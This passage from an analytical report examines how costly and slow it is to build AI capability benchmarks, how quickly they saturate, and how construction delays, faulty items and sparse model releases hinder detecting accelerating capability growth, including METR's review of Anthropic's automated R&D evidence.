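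Lean avoids most of this expense because a computer can check a proof however difficult the problem is. FrontierMath Erdős is the clearest example here of a test that was apparently cheap to build and still hard for the strongest models. But it depended on problems that mathematicians had already spent decades trying to solve, and the supply of such problems is limited. Bloom chose about a tenth of the unsolved problems in his catalogue without a target number, so few others may meet his standard.

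## Whether construction can keep pace with the models

The table compares ten of the tests described so far. Unmarked figures come from the builders or from reports about their work, E marks an estimate by outsiders, and C marks a calculation from published figures. A dash means there is no usable figure.

| Test | Items | People | Hours of human work | Money | Lead time, months | Useful life, months | Faults found later | Access |
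|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 60–100 | – | $190,000–$1.14 million (C) | 2, plus the pilot (C) | – | 43% | Private |
| FrontierMath, Tier 4 | 50 | 30 at one weekend | – | $375,000, authors only (C) | 3–6 (C) | 14 at most (C) | 38% | Private |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | – | – | – | About 1 at most (C) | In use | – | Public |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 93 | 2,265 (E) | $170,000 (E) | – | 12–18 (C) | At least 16% (C) | Public |
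| GPQA | Several hundred | – | – | – | – | 24–30 (C) | – | Public |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Nearly 1,000 | – | $500,000, prizes only | 4 or more (C) | In use after 20 | About 15% or more (E) | Public |
| METR's original suite | 170 | – | 2,529, timing only | Over $150,000, timing only | – | 14 (C) | – | Partly public |
| MirrorCode | 25 programs | 1 main engineer | – | – | – | In use | – | 22 programs public |
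| GDPval | 1,320 | – | 11,990, reviews only (E) | $566,000, reviews only (E) | – | Near saturation by February 2026 | 5% out of date (E) | 220 tasks public |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 | 358 freelancers | 6,960, original jobs (C) | $22,600, purchases only (C) | – | In use | – | Mostly private |

None of the ten tests has a complete published budget. The published amounts cover different parts of the work, so they can't show which test was cheapest. Published lead times are nearly as scarce, because few builders give the date they decided to start.

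The tests that are no longer useful lasted between one and two and a half years. Wherever specialists thoroughly checked a test's answers after release, they found many errors, usually once models were strong enough to help reveal them. Nearly all the tests faced a shortage of people who could do this checking.

Human time went into writing problems for FrontierMath, checking problems for SWE-bench Verified and timing people for METR's suite. GDPval needs more human time whenever a new model appears. Extra staff can speed up writing much more than timing. FrontierMath Erdős, the quickest to build, relied mostly on work that others had already done.

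### A simple model of useful life

A rough calculation shows how these delays interact with the speed of progress. It comes from no published source and applies to tests whose difficulty is measured in human working time. Suppose that when the builders fix the design, the hardest tasks are h times as long as the best model's time horizon. If the horizon doubles every D months, it reaches those tasks after D × log₂(h) months. The builders use up the first L of those months, the lead time, so the useful life U is:

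U = D × log₂(h) − L

With h = 8, the horizon has to double three times. If the lead time is eight months, the test stays useful for 13 months when the horizon doubles every seven months, but for only four months when it doubles every four, even though the construction work is the same.

Developers must release a new test every U months to keep at least one working test available at all times. Each test takes L months to build, so they must have L/U projects, rounded up, under way at once.

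| Design | Useful life at D = 7 | Projects at once | Useful life at D = 4 | Projects at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 8, L = 8 | 13 months | 1 | 4 months | 2 |
| h = 8, L = 4 | 17 months | 1 | 8 months | 1 |
| h = 16, L = 8 | 20 months | 1 | 8 months | 1 |
| h = 16, L = 10 | 18 months | 1 | 6 months | 2 |
| h = 8, L = 11 | 10 months | 2 | 1 month | 11 |
| h = 8, L = 12 | 9 months | 2 | None | No number is enough |

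Cutting a month from the lead time always adds a month of useful life. Doubling h adds D months, so harder tasks extend useful life less when progress is fast. In the fourth row, the harder tasks also take two months longer to build, which cancels half of the four months gained at the faster rate.

Money can help only by shortening the lead time or lengthening the tasks. Hiring more people shortens the lead time, but only until the remaining work has to be done in sequence. The cost of timing people on tasks rises in proportion to the tasks' length. At a doubling time of four months, going from h = 8 to h = 16 doubles both the timing cost and the useful life, so the timing cost per month of useful life stays the same. Going on to h = 32 doubles the timing cost again but increases the useful life by only half.

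Builders who keep h at 8 also face higher costs with each new project, because tasks eight times as long as the current horizon get longer as the horizon grows. Timing costs would grow eightfold a year if the horizon doubled every four months, and about 3.3-fold if it doubled every seven.

Longer tasks also cost more to run. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* reports that 83% to 99% of the spending on each model went to tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra cost an average of $664 per unsolved task and $101 per solved task, and a full run cost about $30,600. A test with plenty of headroom is useful because models still fail most of its tasks, but those failures also make it expensive to run.

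METR's suite allows a rough check of the model. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, it estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes. Measurements proved unreliable above 16 hours, three times that estimate, so the suite should have stayed useful for about six months if time horizons doubled every four months, or 11 months if they doubled every seven. It lasted little more than three months. But the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. Starting from the top of that range, the model predicts between 1.6 and 2.8 months, so the suite may have reached its limit early as much because the starting point was underestimated as because progress was fast.

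METR's next update took nearly ten months. If the models' time horizon doubles every four months, then to have any headroom on release, a test that takes that long to build needs tasks 5.7 times as long as the horizon when work began. If the horizon doubles every seven months, 2.7 times is enough.

The model leaves out several things that shorten a test's useful life. Cheating and contamination can make scores meaningless long before the horizon reaches the hardest task, and faulty items lower the highest achievable score. A high h can also make the test uninformative for its first months, because if every task is far beyond current models, they all score zero, as nearly all of them did on FrontierMath Erdős. Builders can avoid this by including tasks of many lengths, as MirrorCode does, but then only some items are informative at any time.

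Progress is also less smooth than a constant doubling time implies. On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham described sudden jumps roughly every 18 months, most recently when coding agents began to work well. A jump just before a test's release can use up most of its headroom. The formula can't be applied to a test like GPQA, because nobody has shown how to convert its questions into hours of work.

### What sixty benchmarks show about saturation

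Akhtar and colleagues looked for design choices that help a benchmark last. They began with 190 benchmarks from 61 reports by AI developers, kept those that appeared in at least five reports and met other criteria, and added others to fill gaps. Twenty-three researchers then recorded the properties of the resulting 60 benchmarks.

They define a benchmark as saturated when its top scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the apparent ceiling, although their index measures only how close together the scores are. The definition does not require models to match human performance, because models that surpass human performance may still differ from one another.

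The text announces five hypotheses, but the accompanying table lists six:

| Property expected to delay saturation | Result |
|---|---|
| Private test items | No meaningful difference, with only 4 private benchmarks |
| Several languages instead of English only | Less saturation, but these benchmarks were 16 months younger on average |
| Human authors instead of AI-written or mixed items | Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated at similar ages, and AI-written ones were too new to judge |
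| Free-form answers instead of multiple choice | No meaningful difference |
| Being newer and less widely used | Age mattered, but popularity did not once age was taken into account |
| Varied wording instead of templates | No significant difference |

Age has a modest effect on saturation. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the trend alone was not statistically significant. In a regression that combined all the properties, age and the number of items had the most consistent effects. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimise their models for a fixed test. But older tests would also saturate if models became more capable, and the study's data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

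Part of the advantage of larger tests comes from how the index is calculated. In the earlier example of 400 items and top scores from 88% to 92%, the index is 0.84. With the same scores on 10,000 items, it falls to about 0.41 because the standard error is smaller. With 48 items, the number of private problems in FrontierMath's Tier 4, it would be 0.94. Small tests do give less precise scores, which is a real disadvantage, but a large test's lower index doesn't mean that models take longer to master it.

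The count of 29 saturated benchmarks also depends on how the index is calculated. The index sorts benchmarks into five saturation levels. Only 48% stayed at the same level when the researchers compared the top three models instead of the top five, and only 18% did when they gave full weight to the number of items. The ranking from least to most saturated changed much less, so the study is better evidence of which benchmarks are more saturated than of how many are saturated.

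Four private benchmarks are too few to rule out a benefit from secrecy. The cases in the first table don't suggest a large benefit, since the public GPQA outlasted the private Tier 4. Akhtar and colleagues advise builders not to rely on secrecy alone to keep a test useful.

They recommend using more items or harder ones, replacing items regularly, reporting statistical uncertainty, and deciding in advance when to retire a test. Regular replacement does not guarantee that a test will separate the top models. LiveBench, which its builders update to limit contamination, had an index of 0.99, with the top five models within about one percentage point of each other at around 79%. For builders of very hard tests, adding items is the most expensive of these recommendations. Even at Soohak's average of $480 per question, another 1,000 questions would cost $480,000.

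Expert curation is therefore the best-supported design choice, but its cost is rising. GPQA fits the pattern, although it eventually saturated. The five scores that Akhtar and colleagues list for it, between 82.9% and 87.7%, give a saturation index of about 0.8.

### Epoch AI's case for optimism

Burnham and Adamczewski, who build benchmarks for a living, don't think the task is hopeless. On Epoch AI's podcast, Adamczewski accepted that tests become more expensive as models improve, but argued that they also become more valuable, because people have a greater need to know what AI can do as it becomes more powerful. He said that if every existing benchmark were saturated, the one team with an unsaturated test would have something extremely valuable. He suspected that costs and benefits might keep pace with each other.

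Burnham spoke of a "golden age of benchmarking", because there is more to measure in capable models. He suggested judging a benchmark's cost as a percentage of AI companies' revenue. By that standard, even expensive tests are cheap. The upper estimate for all of FrontierMath, about $1.5 million, is 0.015% of $10 billion in annual revenue. Burnham put the leading companies' annual budgets for developing AI in the tens of billions of dollars.

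Construction costs would stay small relative to revenue for some time even if they rose quickly. If the cost of building a test started at $1.5 million and doubled every four months while revenue stayed at $10 billion, a single test would cost 1% of revenue after about two years. If the cost doubled every seven months, that would take three and a half years.

But AI companies' revenue doesn't automatically reach the people who build independent tests. Even with a government grant, Son and colleagues could not afford to run some of the strongest systems on Soohak. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the overall cost of running benchmarks has stayed constant or risen, even though the price of a given level of performance has fallen steeply, and warns that this burdens small academic groups. A company that does pay may want something in return, as OpenAI did when it took ownership of the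 FrontierMath problems it commissioned. METR had difficulty hiring researchers despite the money it had raised, which suggests that more revenue wouldn't quickly solve the problem of finding staff.

Ho objected that time may be a bigger obstacle than money. If a team spends six months building a benchmark, models may be able to solve it by the time it is finished. Burnham answered that builders should release a small sample of the harder tasks early and see how models do on it while building the rest. If models solve the sample, the team can move on to another project. Adamczewski liked the idea and compared it to open-source software, which developers improve in public, whereas academics tend to work on a paper for months before showing it to anyone.

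The cases support this advice on speed, since Epoch AI got early results by releasing FrontierMath and Open Problems before either was complete. But a small sample can't replace the finished test, because its scores are too imprecise to compare similar models.

Burnham also defended benchmarks that turn out to be saturated on release. He considers even a score of 100% useful because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a measurement. This is a fair point about what the models can do, but nobody can use a saturated benchmark to rank them or to measure how far their abilities exceed it.

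Adamczewski's other answer was to separate out the work that people can do in parallel. More staff can speed up that part, and AI tools can help with the rest. He thought more engineers would have sped up MirrorCode, but was less sure that a company with 20 people on such a project would gain as much by expanding the team to 50 or 100. Burnham called the writing of Open Problems "embarrassingly parallelizable", except for his own reviews.

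Suppose an eight-month project has three months of sequential work and five months of work that more people could share. Doubling the staff cuts the lead time to five and a half months, and five times the original staff cuts it to four, but adding people can't cut it below three. In the model above, with h = 8 and a doubling time of four months, these cuts raise the useful life from four months to six and a half and then eight, and it can never exceed nine. Adding people to work in parallel therefore helps a small team a lot, but the returns shrink quickly.

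The pace of construction depends on the type of problem. FrontierMath's successor, Open Problems, grew much more slowly than FrontierMath had. Burnham said the bottleneck was thinking of unsolved problems that are interesting and have answers a program can check. A larger budget would not necessarily produce such ideas sooner.

Adamczewski tentatively guessed that AI had doubled his speed, and he mentioned METR's research on how badly people estimate such gains. If AI halved the whole lead time from eight months to four, useful life at the faster rate would double to eight months. If it halved only the five months of shareable work, the lead time would fall to five and a half months, the same gain as from doubling the staff.

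So far, AI has sped up writing code more than choosing tasks. Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the code for Epoch AI's chess puzzles, while Burnham looked at the results and decided what was wrong with them. He was unimpressed by models' suggestions for Open Problems. Adamczewski found that newer versions of Claude Opus were better at suggesting programs for MirrorCode, though he still had to choose among them. Burnham guessed that it might be six months to three years before an AI could build an entire benchmark on request, and he leaned towards the later end.

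For easier tests, some builders already report something close to that. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that took one week and $1.34 in model usage to build a safety test for models that process images and text. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI systems that write research reports, cost $1,610.61 in model calls for 144 cases, or about $11 each. The $1,610.61 covers only the cases the builders kept, a fifth of the 720 they generated. At the same average cost, all 720 would have cost about $8,050. Neither amount includes human checking.

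The omitted costs may be the most important. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a review of tests for robots and simulated agents, proposes that automation mostly shifts costs from writing and labelling to validation, audits and repairs after release. The review offers this as a hypothesis and gives no totals, because most papers don't report comparable budgets. The hypothesis fits the AI-written coding tests described earlier, whose first version rejected most correct solutions.

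Epoch AI's optimism also rests on changing the kind of test. The traditional reasoning benchmark consists of text questions that are easy to grade and that human experts can answer in a few hours. In its newsletter of May 2026, Epoch AI calls this recipe obsolete and advises builders to give up at least one of its features:

| Feature to give up | Example | Added difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Match furniture parts to steps in the assembly instructions | Models must interpret images |
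| Short tasks | MirrorCode | Long runs and unmeasured human times |
| Easy grading | Remote Labor Index, First Proof | Experts must judge each new system |
| Tasks that human experts can do | FrontierMath: Open Problems | Some problems may have no solution |

The furniture test shows that headroom doesn't always require a large budget. Epoch AI's staff put it together at a team meeting, and the best models scored around 40%. They had no formal human baseline, but light experiments suggested people could finish in well under half an hour. One person can still make an interesting test with images in about a week, by the newsletter's estimate. Such tests maintain the supply of unsaturated benchmarks by targeting the weaknesses that remain, but they can't extend the measurement of an ability that models have already mastered.

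The other three options usually take more time and money, as the newsletter acknowledges. Burnham recommends using existing contests and reviews to reduce the cost of grading. In 2025, the official judges of the International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' work. Burnham would like to see AI systems enter short-story competitions or submit papers to conferences, with AI companies perhaps paying for the extra reviewing. This would avoid setting up a new panel for every test, but many fields already have too few referees, and evaluators would have to wait for the contest's schedule to get scores.

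### The argument that people will lose the ability to check

A more pessimistic view comes from Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, who expect a "post-comprehension regime" in which the usual methods can no longer measure any significant improvement in the strongest models. They define it by four conditions, of which at least one must hold:

- People can't reliably write questions at the frontier of difficulty.
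- Nobody can practically verify a proposed answer key.
- Nobody can judge a complete answer as a whole.
- People can't distinguish a hard question from an ambiguous or broken one.

The cases support the last condition most strongly. Reviewers approved FrontierMath problems, coding tasks and physics questions that later proved faulty, and many of these looked hard because models failed them. The second condition may already hold for parts of CritPt, where the official results are still disputed.

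The other two conditions are harder to find in practice. Experts still graded research proofs at Harvard, although the work was expensive and unpleasant. People can write a useful question without knowing the answer, as unsolved problems show, and a computer can check a Lean proof that no person can follow. Marro and colleagues reply that formal methods still depend on people understanding whether the formal statement means what they intended. The ambiguous Erdős formalisations described earlier support this.

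Marro and colleagues' remedy relies on confirming a particular mistake, which can be much easier than verifying a whole solution. A mathematician who can't check a 50-page proof may still be able to check a counterexample to one of its steps. The researchers call such evidence a witness, and treat an answer as correct if no other model can produce a witness against it that survives review.

One model writes a question and an answer. The other models look for errors in the answer or ambiguity in the question, and a single confirmed objection removes the question. If the question remains, the other models attempt it, and the model that wrote it can accept or challenge each answer. The two sides may then debate for up to five turns each. Models outside the dispute judge it, and people decide only when those models disagree.

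The results go into a statistical model that estimates how good each AI is at answering and at writing hard questions:

P(answer survives) = σ(β − α − δ)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's method, β is the answering model's strength, α is the question author's strength, and δ is how much harder this question is than the author's average. If β exceeds α + δ by 1, the answer should survive 73% of the time. Nobody has to label a question's difficulty in advance.

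Marro and colleagues tested this on eight models, each of which wrote one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The models gave 2,464 answers to the 352 questions. Model usage cost about $3,300, including preliminary studies, and people with master's degrees or doctorates spent about 90 hours on the disputes. At $75 an hour, their time would bring the total to about $10,000, or $29 per question.

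The resulting scores predicted 92% of outcomes on questions left out of the calculation, compared with 65% for a guess based on the overall success rate. The scores had rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85 with three mathematics contests. Replacing the human adjudicators with weak models such as GPT-3.5 hardly changed the rankings, which suggests that a judge can settle a narrow dispute between models that are much better at mathematics than the judge is.

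The experiment is less convincing as a test of the strongest models. The eight models ranged from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, so a method could do well mainly by telling old models from new ones. The best four clustered at the top, and a frontier benchmark needs to separate models like these. The experiment also used only questions that the models could answer without a confirmed mistake, which may exclude problems too hard for all of them.

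Another difficulty is that no critic will raise a mistake that every model shares. Marro and colleagues checked pairs of surviving answers to the same question and found that 4.2% contradicted each other. The rate was at most 0.4% among the strongest models, which could mean that nearly all their surviving answers were right or that the models made the same errors. The classifier that looked for contradictions was itself a language model, GPT-5.4. The researchers acknowledge that an answer is correct only relative to the available critics, and that stronger critics may later overturn it.

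FrontierMath's correction gives the idea some outside support, because people confirmed and repaired errors that an AI-assisted review had found. Specialists can therefore keep some tests sound for longer than their own problem-solving ability would allow. But they may have to wait for models that can find the errors, and this correction came 19 months after the first scores.

The method also needs mistakes that someone can point to, such as a failed software test, a wrong step in a proof, or a 3D model that doesn't match the picture delivered with it. It can't determine whether a client would like the redesigned bathroom. Marro and colleagues say their approach is unsuited to subjective judgements. Builders of tests like GDPval would therefore still have to pay people to compare complete pieces of work, and those comparisons will take longer as the differences become harder to see.

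## What the delay does to detecting capability growth as it happens

Governments and AI companies want to know when models start to improve faster, ideally while it is happening. Three problems make this difficult. A saturated test shows only that a model is at least as good as the test can measure. Faulty items hold scores down, so rising ability can look like a plateau. And even with a perfect test, evaluators need results from several models to distinguish a change of rate from ordinary variation. Building tests faster would help with saturation, but not much with the other two problems.

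### Lower bounds

Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 16 hours, the available suite can't measure anything longer, and the next suite is six months away. The table compares two rates of progress over those six months.

| Months into the gap | Horizon if it doubles every four months | Horizon if it doubles every two months | Result on the saturated suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 16 hours | At least 16 hours |
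| 2 | 23 hours | 32 hours | At least 16 hours |
| 4 | 32 hours | 64 hours | At least 16 hours |
| 6 | 45 hours | 128 hours | At least 16 hours |

The horizon grows 2.8-fold in one case and 8-fold in the other. By the end, the best model completes tasks that take a person working 40 hours a week just over one week in the first case and just over three weeks in the second. METR faced this kind of gap between May and November 2026.

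A lower bound can still reveal a speed-up. If one model has a horizon of four hours and a model released four months later has one of at least 16 hours, the horizon has doubled at least twice, so the doubling time was two months or less. But a lower bound can't show that growth has stayed slow, and it becomes less informative with time. If the best result is still "at least 16 hours" six months later, that result shows only that the horizon doubled at least twice in ten months.

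The first result from a new suite may not settle the question either. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from about half its central estimate to 2.3 times that estimate. Intervals with the same proportions would overlap, running from 24 to 103 hours around the slower result in the table and from 68 to 292 hours around the faster one. Even an exact measurement of 45 hours could fit a horizon that doubled every four months throughout, or one that stayed flat for three months and then doubled every two months.

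The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has kept a nearly saturated test usable by restricting the models. The test, its narrow cyber suite, consists of self-contained security tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that models get only 2.5 million tokens per task because without the cap they succeed too often for time horizons to be calculated. The cap keeps results comparable over time, but those results describe what a model can do on a small token budget. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks on company networks. It finds that recent models benefit most from larger budgets, so the capped trend probably understates recent growth.

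### False plateaus

Suppose that a share e of a test's items reject correct answers, and that a model solves a share p of the sound items. If it earns nothing on the faulty ones, its score is:

score = p(1 − e)

With 30% of items faulty, the ceiling is 70%, and a rise of ten points in true ability adds only seven points to the score. The effect on estimates of capability is worse. Under the S-curve described at the start, a model's capability relative to the test is proportional to the log-odds of its score, ln(p / (1 − p)), so going from 95% to 99%, which cuts failures to a fifth, is a large step. The table shows five successive hypothetical models on a test with 30% faulty items. The last column shows what an analyst would calculate if they believed the maximum score was 100%.

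| True ability on sound items | Score | Real gain in capability | Apparent gain in capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | – | – |
| 70% | 49% | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| 85% | 59.5% | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| 95% | 66.5% | 1.21 | 0.30 |
| 99% | 69.3% | 1.65 | 0.13 |

Each model improves on the last by more than its predecessor did, but the analyst sees progress slowing almost to a stop.

Faulty physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam nearly created this illusion. Before Ansari and colleagues removed them, Claude Fable 5 and Kimi K3 both scored 47.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same. Three models from different companies seemed to have reached the same limit, with more than half the test unsolved. After the removal, Fable 5 scored 75.7%, Kimi K3 72.8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.7%.

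The formula fits these results fairly well. With p at 78.7% and e at 43%, it predicts 45% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its predictions for the other two, 43% and 42%, are further from their actual scores. The audit covered only GPT-5.6 Sol's failures, so the other models probably earned some credit on questions that the formula counts as lost.

The formula also assumes that faults affect every model equally, but the fault in PHYBench did not. Its software rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form. Gemini 3.1 Pro originally scored 46.5%, Claude Fable 5 39.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 26.5%. After correction, all three scored between 87% and 91%, with GPT-5.6 Sol slightly ahead. Anyone tracking progress with the original scores would have concluded that the newer models were worse at physics than the older Gemini.

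A false plateau can last a long time because nobody has an obvious reason to look for errors. FrontierMath's faults, for example, came to light 18 months after its first scores. Until such faults are found, scores capped by a benchmark's errors look the same as a real slowdown.

### Why a change of rate needs several models

Suppose the test is perfect and has plenty of headroom, and the doubling time falls from four months to two. After t months, the horizon is 2^(t/4) times as long as it would have been on the old trend. That is 1.4 times as long after two months and twice as long after four.

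Models also vary around the trend, because developers release them at irregular intervals and some are much larger than others. If a typical model differs from the trend by a factor of 1.5, a model at 1.4 times the predicted horizon is unremarkable. A model at twice the predicted horizon is some evidence of faster growth, but it could be a single jump. Two or three such models in a row would be much better evidence, but evaluators have to wait for developers to release them.

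### Recovering the trend by backfilling

Backfilling can often close such a gap later. In the six-month example, evaluators could test every model from the gap once the longer suite was ready, and in a few weeks they would have a good idea which column of the first table was right. But someone who had to decide in the third month whether to release a model, or how closely to guard it, would not have known whether the horizon was 27 hours or 45.

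Backfilling can also change estimates of past growth. When METR enlarged its suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, which raised the implied growth from 10-fold to 17-fold per year. The change came from measuring existing models again. METR noted that its new estimate for the trend as a whole was within the old confidence interval, so the earlier figure was imprecise but not clearly wrong.

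A new test can measure old models only if those models are still available and the test includes some items they can solve. FrontierMath Erdős has no such items.

### Joining tests in the Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test covers only a short stretch of the trend, so Epoch AI combines many of them in its Epoch Capabilities Index. It fits the S-curve of Ho and colleagues to all the scores at once:

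score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, and D_b and α_b are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores.

Suppose an easy test has difficulty 0 and a hard one has difficulty 4, both with a slope of 1. Models with capabilities of 1, 3 and 5 would score 73%, 95% and 99% on the easy test, and 5%, 27% and 73% on the hard one. If the weakest model took only the easy test and the strongest took only the hard one, nobody could compare their scores directly. But if the middle model took both, its two scores would show how far apart the tests are in difficulty, and all three models could be placed on the same scale.

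Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with three or fewer scores because these do little to connect the benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set both using one old benchmark. Epoch AI's public index uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

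The index doesn't require any particular test, but it needs some that the newest models neither fail nor master. Scores rise by about 25 percentage points per unit of capability in the middle of the S-curve, but by only about one point per unit at a score of 99%. On a test of 100 items with a slope of 1, one more correct answer raises the estimated capability by 0.04 units when the score is near 50%, but by 0.7 units when the score goes from 98 to 99. A single faulty item can therefore greatly change the estimate for a very strong model.

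Adding a very hard test doesn't solve this immediately. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. The index becomes reliable at the top only after models start to make progress on the new tests and enough older models have taken them.

Ho and colleagues also simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress to see how soon the method would detect it. Detection took two to three months when noise was moderate and all models sped up, which they suggested could give the world an early warning. Noise affected detection time most, and raising it from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection also took longer when only a quarter of the models sped up.

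The simulation's result is optimistic for two reasons. The simulation assumes that benchmarks keep getting harder at a steady pace, so the two to three months include no delay for building new tests. The method also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations without a speed-up. If one in ten monitored periods contained a real doubling and the method caught them all, 100 periods would produce 10 real alarms and about 34 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be real. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation, alongside other evidence.

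### Where the time went in three cases

In an analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI dates a speed-up in its index to 8 April 2024. It fitted a single straight line, and then two lines that meet at a break, to the scores of the 17 models that had set a new record. The two lines fit better, with the index rising by 8.3 points per year before the break and 15.5 points per year after it. However, the 90% interval for the date of the break runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the new rate could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one.

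The data therefore run 20 months past the break. Test construction seems to explain little of that delay, because tests such as GPQA were already available and could still separate the models. The time needed to gather enough data to detect the break explains more. GPT-4 Turbo led in April 2024 with 127.3 points, and at the old rate the best model would have reached about 133 by mid-December. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 that month, more than a year ahead of the old trend. By this rough calculation, the evidence took about eight months to accumulate, and analysis took the other twelve. Ho and colleagues didn't publish their method until December 2025. Even then, they estimated a 1.95-fold increase, just under the twofold threshold they had set for an alarm.

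A second analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), compared eight types of curve on four measures of progress. Three of the measures showed a speed-up: the index, METR's time horizons and a combined mathematics score. The best fit was usually two lines, one for reasoning models (which generate intermediate steps before answering) and one for other models. Several other curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise rate.

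The fourth measure, a machine-learning test called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. This may be because it allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, but it also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Epoch AI says the main limit on its analysis is the shortage of tests that cover enough model releases. A delay in building a test can still affect the result two years after a change, if the test came too late to record the earlier trend and nobody has since run older models on it.

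In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI models' time horizon on its cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months, which is 2.8-fold growth per year. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth per year. AISI published the new figure in May. By then, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had done much better than either trend predicted, and AISI wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether those results marked a new trend.

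The revision took three months of further results and analysis, and publication took about three more. The February estimate doesn't depend much on any one model, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one is left out. The question about the newest models is open partly because there are only two of them.

The other reason is that few long tasks have been built. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time, even with the token cap. More releases will add data points, but on these tasks most will only give lower bounds on the models' ability. AISI is therefore developing harder evaluations, including some with active defenders.

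A randomised trial of AI help for laboratory novices ran from June to August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. Analysis and publication took five or six months, on top of the trial itself and the earlier work of designing tasks and recruiting participants. When the results appeared, the models used in the trial were at least one generation old. The highest score in Epoch AI's table rose from about 149 among models released by the end of June 2025 to 154 among those released by the end of the year.

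In a trial like this, statistics mainly determine how many people the organisers need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 20% to 40%, they would need about 80 people in each group. For a rise from 5% to 10%, they would need about 430. The success rates are invented, but these standard calculations show why the hardest laboratory tasks make the most expensive trials. Participants can work at the same time if there is enough laboratory space, so a larger trial need not take much longer.

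Backfilling is hardly possible here because someone who has completed the tasks is no longer a novice, so every additional model requires new participants. A single trial also measures AI help at only one point in time, so it can't show whether that help is improving faster.

Shorter tests are easier to repeat. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for recovering a virus as those using only the internet. But someone who can write a feasible protocol may still fail to carry it out in the lab.

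### What a test saturated on release can answer

On Epoch AI's podcast, Burnham defended tests that are saturated on release. His defence holds for checking whether a model has reached a given level of ability. If a company's policy requires stronger security once a model can complete 12-hour tasks, a model that completes every 12-hour task in a test has met the condition, even though the test has no headroom left. But the company can't tell from the result whether the model has also passed a higher threshold, or how quickly its ability grew.

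Ho and colleagues warn that judging the speed of progress by how quickly successive tests saturate can mislead, because the tests may be close together in difficulty. Three tests that saturate within a month could all measure nearly the same level of capability.

### Deciding on thresholds without a usable test

Developers often have to show that a model is still below a dangerous level and needs no further safeguards. A saturated test can't support that conclusion, so the developer can either act as if the model has crossed the threshold or look for other evidence.

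Anthropic's February 2026 risk report included a section on whether AI could automate research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal test suites, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of staff about their use of the model.

METR (2026) judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing by Anthropic and its coarse questions, and because METR's own earlier research had shown that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

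By the autumn, the system cards Anthropic publishes with new models included estimates of the acceleration. Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* cites a figure of at least 1.5 times the earlier rate from the Claude Opus 5.5 card, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports a figure of 1.7 times from the Haiku 5.5 card.

METR published an estimate on 5 November, after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR's figure was higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models, three of which had finished training between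 July and October.

Outsiders therefore faced a delay unrelated to building tests. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at public models could argue that capabilities had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and that the rate of growth had otherwise not changed. The internal models made that explanation much harder to defend.

Even so, the estimate is uncertain. According to Infobae, METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research, according to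 Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

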